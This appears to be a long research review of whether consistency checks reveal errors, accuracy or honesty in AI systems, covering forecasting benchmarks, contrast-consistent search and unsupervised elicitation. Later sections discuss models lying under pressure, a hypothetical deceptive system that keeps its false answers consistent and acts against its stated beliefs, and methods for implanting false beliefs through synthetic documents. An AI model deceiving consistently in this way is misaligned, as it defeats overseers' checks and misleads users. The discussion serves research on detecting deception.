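Fluri and colleagues trained a model to predict whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation, then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the model changed its verdict only if it had been close to undecided. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" verdicts. As in chess, a targeted search exposed a weakness that random sampling had mostly missed. But this search required access to the model's internals, which an outside tester may not have.

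The bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real defendants and ten altered versions of each, five less serious and five more serious. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, decided whether to grant bail in each version. For 78 defendants (5%), the model's decisions moved in the wrong direction, so that a defendant could have done better with a worse record. Only ten of these were reversals between yes and no, and the rest involved an answer of "undecided". The rate is probably low partly because the task is simple. With only a few facts about each defendant, a model can be consistent by following a crude rule, even if its decisions are wrong.

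A sound check flags only real errors, which limits how its question can be worded. Earlier researchers had asked whether a defendant would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues mostly avoided that question because, beyond some number of crimes, one more might conceivably make reoffending less likely. A model that answered accordingly might be correct but still be flagged. Asking about bail avoids this problem, but it relies on the premise that a worse record should never help a defendant, which is a moral judgment that almost everyone accepts rather than a rule of logic.

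Soundness can also fail when answers affect the world. Suppose people trust a forecasting system enough to act on its predictions. If it announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it announces a 90% chance that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it probably survives. Either forecast would come true if the system published it alone, but together they violate the negation condition. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle such predictions. The modest case still holds for chess positions and for most questions whose answers don't depend on what the system says.

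### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Many people want consistency checks to do more than find mistakes. If more consistent systems were also more accurate, people could use a consistency score to decide which system's forecasts to trust, years before the outcomes are known.

Paleka and colleagues tested this. They needed questions with known outcomes that the models couldn't have learned in training, so they collected 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all resolved in mid-2024. They built forecasters from eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, prompting some to reason before answering. Then they compared each forecaster's average violation on the ten checks with its Brier score. They excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the relationship look stronger.

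This table shows the correlations when violations are measured by guaranteed betting profit. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
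| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 for the conditional check is striking, but it is the best of twenty results, and each column rests on only a dozen or so forecasters, several of them built on the same model. With twelve independent forecasters, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The −0.36 for negation falls short of that, so it is not evidence that self-contradiction goes with accuracy. The correlations also depend on how violations are scored. Paleka and colleagues also scored them by how far they exceeded ordinary sampling noise, which raised the correlation for expected evidence from 0.20 to 0.77 on the questions from forecasting sites.

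The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, so their performance probably isn't due to luck alone. They may do well because they are harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies negation, paraphrase and expected evidence without knowing anything, but it fails the conditional check. Its answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the two events happening together, and it gave 0.5.

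Better models were still far from consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the forecasting-site questions.

The benchmark for 2028 applies the same idea where no outcomes exist yet. It has 900 questions, combined into 300 groups for each of the ten checks. GPT-4o, prompted to reason first, failed 49% of the negation groups and 66% of the conditional groups, but only 7% of the consequence groups. Nobody will know until 2028 whether these figures predict its accuracy on the same questions. The benchmark does have one practical advantage, which is that a model can't memorise the answers, because there are none. (A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, and Paleka and colleagues suggest that a future version keep some questions secret.)

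### Results that point the other way

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), however, concluded in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* that consistency and accuracy were independent. They reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch models repeating common human misconceptions, such as those about eating watermelon seeds. Larger models in Meta's OPT family generally answered the reworded questions more consistently, but accuracy fell with size before recovering in the largest models.

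The choice of questions may explain this. A model that has learned more from human writing has also learned more human misconceptions, and it can repeat a popular falsehood however the question is worded. Paraphrase checks are weakest against these stable errors, but they could still be useful alongside other measurements. In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues used hand-made paraphrases of factual questions and combined consistency with other measurements that earlier researchers had linked to accuracy.

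Chess offers a cleaner comparison, because testers can hold playing strength fixed. Fluri and colleagues ran their checks on two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules that human experts wrote. The rule-based version evaluates less well, so the researchers let it search about fifty times as many nodes so that both versions played as strongly as Leela. At equal strength, the neural version had differences above 0.25 on recommended moves in 5.1% of positions, about three times the rule-based version's 1.6%.

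They then gave the older version no more search than the neural one, which made it a much weaker player. Its failure rate on recommended moves rose to 4.4%, still slightly below the neural version's. It did far worse on rotations and reflections, where discrepancies exceeded 0.25 in 12.4% of positions, against 3.6% for the neural version. Ranking these engines by consistency could therefore give the right or wrong order of strength, depending on the rule used. This doesn't weaken the modest case, because every large discrepancy was still an error.

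### Large gaps in coherence, small gaps in accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar have since compared more models on a narrower task. Their September 2026 study covers 15 models and 365,100 answers. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the models saw the last 60 daily returns and answered 14 questions about the range of the next day's return, each in a fresh session.

Average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

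Averaging helps explain the contrast between the ranges. Repairing answers with an arbitrage profit of 0.2 means changing at least one of them by 0.2, which reduces the total squared error by at least 0.2², or 0.04. Averaged over 14 questions, this improves the Brier score by about 0.003, so a model can be badly incoherent on one answer and lose little average accuracy.

The same calculation shows that part of the correlation is arithmetic. Incoherence alone added at least 0.003 to Mistral Small 3.2's Brier score, about 15% of the gap between the best and worst scores. One possible explanation for the rest of the agreement between the rankings is that some of the models learned the outcomes in training, which would have made them both accurate and coherent. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

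A second set of experiments, all on GPT-OSS-120B, makes it harder to treat coherence as a fixed property of a model. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to the question, such as the remark about coffee mentioned earlier or a statement that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes increased incoherence, the worst by an order of magnitude. The largest effects came from the optimistic note and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. An increase of that size would move the most coherent of the 15 models a good part of the way towards the others.

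Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Naming the company increased it slightly, and adding a news headline increased it a lot. Instructions on how to make the forecast also increased it, but a simple table of past frequencies reduced it.

GPT-OSS-120B usually gave incoherent numbers when asked the 14 related questions separately, as different users would ask them. Asking all 14 at once nearly eliminated the incoherence, so the model could produce coherent numbers. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little because 95% of the answers were identical every time, which means the incoherence wasn't random noise.

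Harder questions also increased incoherence. Adding questions about two stocks together, or about several days together, raised the arbitrage profit, and more tightly connected sets produced more incoherence even when the number of questions was held fixed. Forecasts for a single trading day two, five or ten years away were three to four times as incoherent as forecasts for the next day. Andrews and Sarkar say they haven't shown that the ranking of the 15 models holds under other prompts. Anyone using such a ranking to choose a forecaster should first repeat it with the prompts that real users will send.

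### Could general ability explain the link?

All these correlations may reflect general capability. More capable models tend to give more consistent answers and also forecast better, so the two scores rise together even if neither affects the other. Paleka and colleagues say this accounts for part of their result.

One partial test compares consistency scores with error rates on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that researchers often use as a rough measure of general ability. Among the forecasters tested, error rates on MMLU's college-level questions had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores had only slightly higher correlations, at 0.62 and 0.49, but the conditional check had much higher ones, at 0.92 and 0.71.

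If consistency and accuracy were related only because both depend on whatever MMLU measures, then in the simplest linear model their correlation would equal the correlation of consistency with MMLU multiplied by the correlation of MMLU with accuracy. The first factor can't exceed 1, so the product couldn't exceed 0.55 on one set of questions or 0.38 on the other. The conditional check's correlation with accuracy is well above the limit on both sets. Allowing for the small sample, something other than exam performance probably connects consistency with forecasting.

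That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the common cause could be a more specific ability. Forecasting and conditional probability both require a model to reason carefully about uncertain events, and an exam on college subjects measures this only indirectly. The Brier scores also depend partly on how recent each model's training data are, which weakens their relation to any measure of ability.

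Changing a model's ability or consistency and measuring the effect on accuracy is more informative than comparing different models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) varied whether models could reason before answering and whether they could run code. Without these aids, the models generally violated Bayes' rule, which governs how probabilities should change with new evidence, but with them they came close to an ideal reasoner's independently calculated answers. The same aids improved both coherence and accuracy, as the common-cause account predicts. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted one forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

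I would not conclude from this that consistency scores are useless for ranking.

A consistency score can indicate accuracy even if consistency doesn't cause accuracy. If ability drives both, the score is a fair guide to accuracy as long as ability is the main difference between the systems. It stops being a fair guide when something else keeps a system's answers from reflecting its ability.

### Finding errors within a single model

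Comparing answers from the same model removes differences in general ability. In October 2026, Potash did this in *Latent Coherence* with seven current models, using invented scenarios for which he could calculate the correct probabilities exactly.

In one scenario, several sources, some more careful than others, report on whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked each model for the probability of closure. In separate conversations, he asked for the probability that one source, a newspaper, was careful, the probability of closure if it was careful, and the probability of closure if it was careless. The correct answers to these three questions were 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374, which imply a probability of closure of 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. This is the expected-evidence check from the table of ten, applied to something the model has to infer.

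The best models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed on average by less than two percentage points from the answers implied by their other estimates. Simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, caught very few errors in any of the seven models. The failures were concentrated in scenarios that linked several claims and described the evidence only in words. Testers of current models will need harder checks than negation to find many errors.

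In every model, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When a model was clearly inconsistent, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when it was consistent. Potash measured distances in log-odds, which give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Expected evidence had been a poor guide to accuracy when Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters on real events. Potash instead compared answers from the same model, and measured their errors against exact probabilities rather than single outcomes that might have gone either way.

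As in chess, part of this relation is guaranteed. If two ways of deriving the same probability give different results, at least one result is wrong, and a bigger gap implies a bigger minimum error. The difficulty of a scenario could also cause both inconsistency and error. Neither point matters much if the only goal is to find which answers to double-check.

A consistency check alone does not show which answer to believe. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly inconsistent, the answer implied by its other estimates was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, this happened only 28% of the time, so the direct answer was usually better. A tester without the correct answers could not have known which of these patterns a model followed.

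The pattern of answers does occasionally help locate the mistake. Potash asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if a laboratory charged all of them slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly answered every question about the separate production lines, and those answers implied a share of 0.605. But its direct answer was 0.6735, which is exactly the share that kept their capacity among the batteries the laboratory had actually charged slowly. The model had ignored that more of those batteries came from the better production line.

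Potash also separated stable inconsistencies from noise by asking some questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average inconsistency, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's persisted. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference. This needn't conflict with Filbry and colleagues' results, because they compared models with and without the ability to reason, while all seven of Potash's models reasoned before answering.

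### None of these systems had a reason to lie

In all of these studies, researchers asked for a best estimate and gave the system no incentive to give a false one. As far as anyone knows, the errors were honest mistakes. The correlations between consistency and accuracy therefore describe systems that are trying to answer correctly, and there is no reason to assume they hold for a system that isn't.

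If ability makes answers consistent, as the common-cause explanation holds, then a capable deceiver can keep its false answers consistent too. In the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, models trained with more computing power had more factual knowledge but lied more often under pressure. A tester who ranked such models by consistency might put the least honest ones at the top.

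## The case that consistency can point to the truth

Some researchers hope that consistency can be much stronger evidence of truth than the modest view allows. On that view, a contradiction proves an error, but consistency proves very little. These researchers think the true answers to a large set of questions fit together in a way that few other sets of answers do. If so, searching for answers that fit together could recover what a model knows without labels, which are answers someone has already marked as right or wrong.

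This need not contradict the count of possible worlds, in which every false world was as consistent as the true one. That count considered only logic, and where the answers came from is also evidence. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1940s, usually with examples about witnesses.

### Agreeing witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the basic argument in 1946, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. He considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence by itself. But a witness giving a false report could have told any of a huge number of stories, so it is very unlikely that several such witnesses would tell the same one.

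Suppose that one of ten people committed a crime, and that each is equally likely to be guilty. Two witnesses each name the right person half the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine people. The first witness names Smith. The chance of this was 1/2 if Smith is guilty and 1/18 if someone else is, because the witness errs half the time and one error in nine names Smith. The report is nine times as likely if Smith is guilty, so it raises the odds of Smith's guilt from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. When the second witness also names Smith, the odds rise ninefold to 9:1, or 90%. A third witness naming Smith would raise them to 81:1, or nearly 99%.

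Now suppose the second witness copied the first. He would have named Smith whether or not Smith was guilty, so the probability stays at 50%.

Lewis thought that agreement could only increase credibility that the reports already had. A novel can be perfectly coherent without giving anyone a reason to believe it. Laurence BonJour disagreed with Lewis in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them were known to be habitual liars.

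The mathematics supports Lewis's view. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) generalised an earlier proof by Michael Huemer and stated two conditions that agreement has to meet. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two reports of it.

- Independence: once we know whether A is true, one report gives no further information about the other. That is, P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and the same holds with not-A in place of A.
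- Partial reliability: each report alone makes A more likely without making it certain, so 1 > P(A | E) > P(A).

If the reports are independent but P(A | E) = P(A) for each of them, their agreement doesn't change the probability of A. With ten suspects, this is the case when each witness is right one time in ten. Twenty such witnesses could name Smith and the probability of his guilt would still be 10%. If the witnesses are habitual liars who are each right one time in twenty, two of them naming Smith lowers the probability to about 2.4%.

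This result seems wrong to many people, and Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a good explanation of why. When we know nothing about a witness, we tend to imagine someone as likely to tell the truth as to lie. But with ten suspects, such a person names the culprit half the time, which is five times better than chance. A witness with no credibility, who does no better than chance, would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

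Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of truth when there are fewer ways to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is right half the time does no better than chance, and neither does a crowd of such people. Many consistency checks on AI systems use yes-or-no questions.

Sources can also lose independence in a less obvious way, by inferring their reports from a shared observation. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder case in which one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The three reports fit together. But if all three sources saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the rest, the detective has only one observation. The same problem arises when an AI system answers related questions by reasoning from a single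 belief. Better reasoning makes its answers more consistent, but their consistency is then weaker evidence that they are true.

Even when both conditions hold, we cannot infer the probability of truth from a coherence score. Olsson compares two witnesses who both say that a die landed on one with a hundred witnesses, of whom 99 say "one" and the last says "one or two". The pair is more coherent on a natural measure of overlap, but anyone would trust the hundred more. According to *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, later proofs strongly indicate that every non-trivial probabilistic measure has some problem of this kind.

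### How many witnesses is one model?

A tester can ask one model the same question fifty times and tally the answers. The model is usually better than chance, so its answers are partially reliable, but they may not be independent.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with fifty samples per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time. If the samples had been independent and that accurate, agreement among forty of the fifty would have made an answer practically certain to be right. But when at least 80% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52% of the time, which is very close to what we would expect if the samples were copies of a single answer.

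Agreement was a better guide when the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned before answering. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when agreement was high. Agreement was also a better guide on competition mathematics, where answers range from 0 to 999, than on the four-option questions. The witness argument predicts this because there are many more possible wrong answers, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

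GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but the problem also appears in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which had language models emulate voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and using five runs instead of one did not detectably change the errors for the worst-represented group.

Different models are more independent than repeated runs of one model, but they still often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), unanimous agreement among ten model judges provided only as much evidence as agreement among 3.51 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were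 answered correctly by at least one model.

So counting votes recovers only part of what the models know.

### Searching for truth inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for consistency there instead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for it in activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. A model that has learned to imitate people may repeat their mistakes even when its activations contain the information needed to spot them. If the activations represent truth somewhere, that representation should obey logic and give a claim and its negation opposite values. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features would do this.

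Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps.

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one version in this contrast pair is true.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Normalise them. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the last word is the less interesting difference. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", removes it.
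4. Fit a probe, a simple formula that turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, to be read as the probability that the version is true.

Nobody gives the probe any correct answers. Instead, a computer adjusts it to make a penalty as small as possible. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's numbers for the "Yes" and "No" versions, the penalty for a question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the negation condition again. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes low confidence. The full penalty is 0.25 for answers of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. The second term wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could then avoid any penalty by giving 0 to both versions. The first term adds a penalty of 1 in that case.

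A probe that gave 1 to every falsehood and 0 to every truth would have the same penalty as a perfect one. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one, which is a small use of labels. They say that conjunctions could in principle distinguish the two readings. Swapping true and false throughout leaves every negation pair consistent, but it makes "A and B" behave like "A or B".

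The tests covered six models and ten sets of questions. The averages here exclude one model that had already trained on most of the questions. The probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Consistency therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the models directly and training probes on labels.

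The more exciting result came from a test in which Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the models would imitate the mistakes. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe thus seems to identify the truth even when the model's output is false, as a lie detector would need to. But the prefix had little effect on most of the models, and they behaved much the same when the answers in it were correct, so the unusual format may have confused UnifiedQA without prompting it to imitate anything. Burns and colleagues also say that they didn't test a model that was actively lying.

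It is also unclear how much of the success came from the consistency penalty. A simpler method took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction in which these differences varied most. It scored 70.1%, only about a percentage point lower. Truth seems to have been one of the most prominent differences within the pairs, so almost any reasonable search would have found it. This is good evidence that models represent truth in an accessible way, but weaker evidence that consistency identifies truth. A later proof also showed that arbitrary features can satisfy the same penalty.

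### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to fix this by requiring more than an absence of contradictions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels such that a model can also predict each one from the others. It uses pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants.

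Given a pile of claims, ICM has to mark each one true or false. It scores a set of labels as

α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim, it includes a term for how much probability the model gives to that claim's hidden label when shown all the other claims with their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from examples. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposite claims, one about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other about whether writing correct code or cheating on its tests is more harmless. The labels follow a recognisable rule if they favour honesty and correct code, but not if they favour honesty and cheating.

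Counting contradictions is necessary because marking every claim "true" would also be very predictable. The logical rules are simple. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, B can't be better than A.

Two thousand claims have too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts by labelling about eight claims at random. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates more likely given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and recalculates the score. It keeps the change if the score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it recover from a bad start. It can also return to claims it has already labelled. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy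 fell only moderately.

They then trained Meta's Llama models on the finished labels and tested them on new claims. The table compares the results with those from other sources of labels and from contrast-consistent search. All figures are percentages correct.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from the dataset | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
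| Is this claim true, or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 81.9 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels in three of the tasks. In the Alpaca task, ICM beat the dataset's training labels, which are single human judgements. The "correct" answer in that task is the one a majority of four people preferred, so the result shows that ICM can be less noisy than one annotator, which is a more modest achievement than finding out something people don't know.

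The blog task comes closer to that. Five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time on a sample of the test posts, about 20 points below the model trained with ICM. Their labels were also perfectly consistent. So consistency alone hadn't helped the humans, but combined with what the model had learned from text, it worked nearly as well as correct labels would have.

Wen and colleagues then used ICM's labels instead of human preferences to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied ICM to moral judgements, where it outperformed both pretrained models and chatbots.

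In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and randomly flipped some until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models did better with ICM's labels. The researchers attribute this to ICM's mistakes matching the model's own understanding of the task. That match helps on a benchmark, but it also means that the remaining errors are systematic, like those of witnesses who share a misconception.

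### Why would this work?

The witness argument can't justify ICM, because it assumes the witnesses are independent, and ICM chooses each label to fit the others.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a different justification. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together, and treats ICM as closely related to methods that maximise coherence. A set of answers with a high probability has a short description, meaning that someone who already had the model would need few extra bits to write it down. Statisticians have long preferred hypotheses with short descriptions because long ones tend to fit chance patterns in the data.

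What counts as short depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this type, the worst-case guarantee of accuracy is best when the probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generated the true answers. The closest available probabilities come from a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. The theorem covers learning from some correct labels plus many unlabelled questions. For learning without labels, Qiu and colleagues have only a conjecture about when the same reasoning applies.

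This is Lewis's second condition in another form. The pretrained model provides the initial credibility, and the search for coherence amplifies it. If the model's probabilities already lean towards the truth, the most coherent labels will probably be close to it, but there is no reason to expect coherence to correct a popular mistake that the probabilities favour.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by designing an impossible task. They made pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as "better", and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A preference for the sun is perfectly consistent, but it isn't what the model associates with good poetry. In their terms, a concept has to be salient to the model for ICM to find it.

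### Which parts matter?

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM. They measured how much of the gap each part could close between a pretrained model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy after seeing many correctly labelled ones.

Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correct labels. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it was doing. Much of ICM's improvement over direct questioning may come from the same effect. Shrivastava and colleagues also noticed a stray space at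 the end of the original prompts, which probably made the models' performance before ICM look worse than it was.

The two most useful ingredients were logical consistency and bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next. Together they closed 83–100% of the gap without directly maximising mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues had considered the most important part of their method. Mutual predictability may still contribute, since bootstrapping chooses new labels based on old ones and so tends to make them predictable. But the simpler method is much faster. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a large Llama model on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled a thousand in about forty minutes.

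It is encouraging for the ambitious view that enforcing consistency helped at all. When a model in the maths task rated two conflicting solutions as correct, the rule kept only the one the model was more confident about. This works when the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness than its yes-or-no verdict, so it again depends on the model being partly reliable.

TruthfulQA should have been the most impressive of the original results, because its questions are about popular falsehoods, but the 90.9% is partly an artefact. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule had used the correct labels. It required answers to a question to receive the same label whenever their true labels were the same. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that recognised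 one of these as wrong would automatically label the others correctly.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search finished. Someone using ICM because they had no correct labels couldn't have seen this peak, so they wouldn't have known to stop there.

More data didn't help the simple unsupervised methods much either. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, models trained on correct labels improved by roughly ten points, while models trained with the unsupervised methods improved by less, and usually not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs taught the models something new, which searching a model's existing knowledge could not do.

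They acknowledge that their own tests were favourable. The datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim had an objective answer, and no other feature was more prominent than truth. They see no strong reason to expect such methods to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because some false human beliefs are both consistent and salient. Two months later, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the tests less favourable in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and no technique performed reliably.

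## How a wrong or deceptive system can pass every check

Sceptics expected these methods to struggle outside favourable datasets. They think that consistency is the wrong kind of evidence for honesty, and that better consistency checks won't fix this.

### Same answers, different beliefs

Honesty is a relation between what a system says and what it believes, but a consistency check examines only what the system says. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents a system's beliefs as a model of the world that gives a probability to each possible answer. The paper defines an honest answer as the most probable one according to that model. The same answer to the same question can therefore be honest from one system and dishonest from another.

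No condition on outputs can define honesty, however many questions it involves. Suppose two systems give the same answer to every question, but only one believes its answers, like the honest but mistaken system and the deceptive one in the example of the engineer's dam. Either both satisfy the condition or neither does, so the condition misclassifies one of them.

Consistency can still be evidence of honesty without defining it, just as a high temperature can be evidence of an infection. But the strength of that evidence depends on how often dishonest systems also pass, which the checks can't measure.

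Some philosophers would deny that the pair can exist. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues under which a system believes a claim if it acts as though it observes that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. Under this definition, two systems that would behave identically in all possible circumstances could hardly differ in their beliefs.

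This reply works against the most extreme version of the argument, but it doesn't help the engineer much. Behaviour includes actions as well as answers. If she put the deceptive system in charge of evacuation plans, it might quietly move people out of the valley, while the mistaken one would leave them there. Her consistency checks don't cover either action. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe, but in ordinary conversation a language model takes few actions other than making statements.

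### Answering from a false world

The simplest example of a wrong system that passes every check is a dogmatist, which picks one false possible world and answers every question as if it were the actual one. It gives probability 1 to every claim that is true in that world and 0 to every other claim.

The dogmatist passes all ten checks in the earlier table because its answers come from a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one world. Its arbitrage profit is zero however many questions a tester asks. Suppose it is certain the dam will stand, and the engineer asks how likely an earthquake is if the dam fails. Any answer passes the conditional check, because the check multiplies that answer by the probability the dogmatist gives to the dam failing, which is zero.

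Researchers can now build something close to a dogmatist. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies how to implant a false belief in a language model by training it on synthetic documents that treat the falsehood as fact. The researchers started with poor documents and had Anthropic's Claude revise them in different ways. Implanting the belief worked much better when the documents agreed more closely with a description of the false world and stated its facts more directly. The documents' realism and the apparent credibility of their sources mattered much less.

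That method needs a newly trained model for each set of false beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a single model that believes whatever its prompt marks as a fact. The model's belief in facts it hadn't seen in training grew steadily each time the number of training facts multiplied. Such a model is wrong about the implanted topic but, as far as anyone can tell, sincere.

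### Fifty per cent on everything

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks: the three mentioned earlier, plus consequence, "and", "or" and and-or. Its answers on P, Q, P-and-Q and P-or-Q would all be right if there were a 50% chance that both P and Q happen and a 50% chance that neither does.

The forecaster fails the "but" check. If P has a 50% chance and Q-but-not-P has a 50% chance, then P-or-Q must have a 100% chance, but the forecaster gives it 50% too. A bettor can sell the forecaster one ticket on P and one on Q-but-not-P for 0.5 each, buy a ticket on P-or-Q from it for 0.5, and keep 0.5 whatever happens. The forecaster also fails the two conditional checks, for the reason given earlier.

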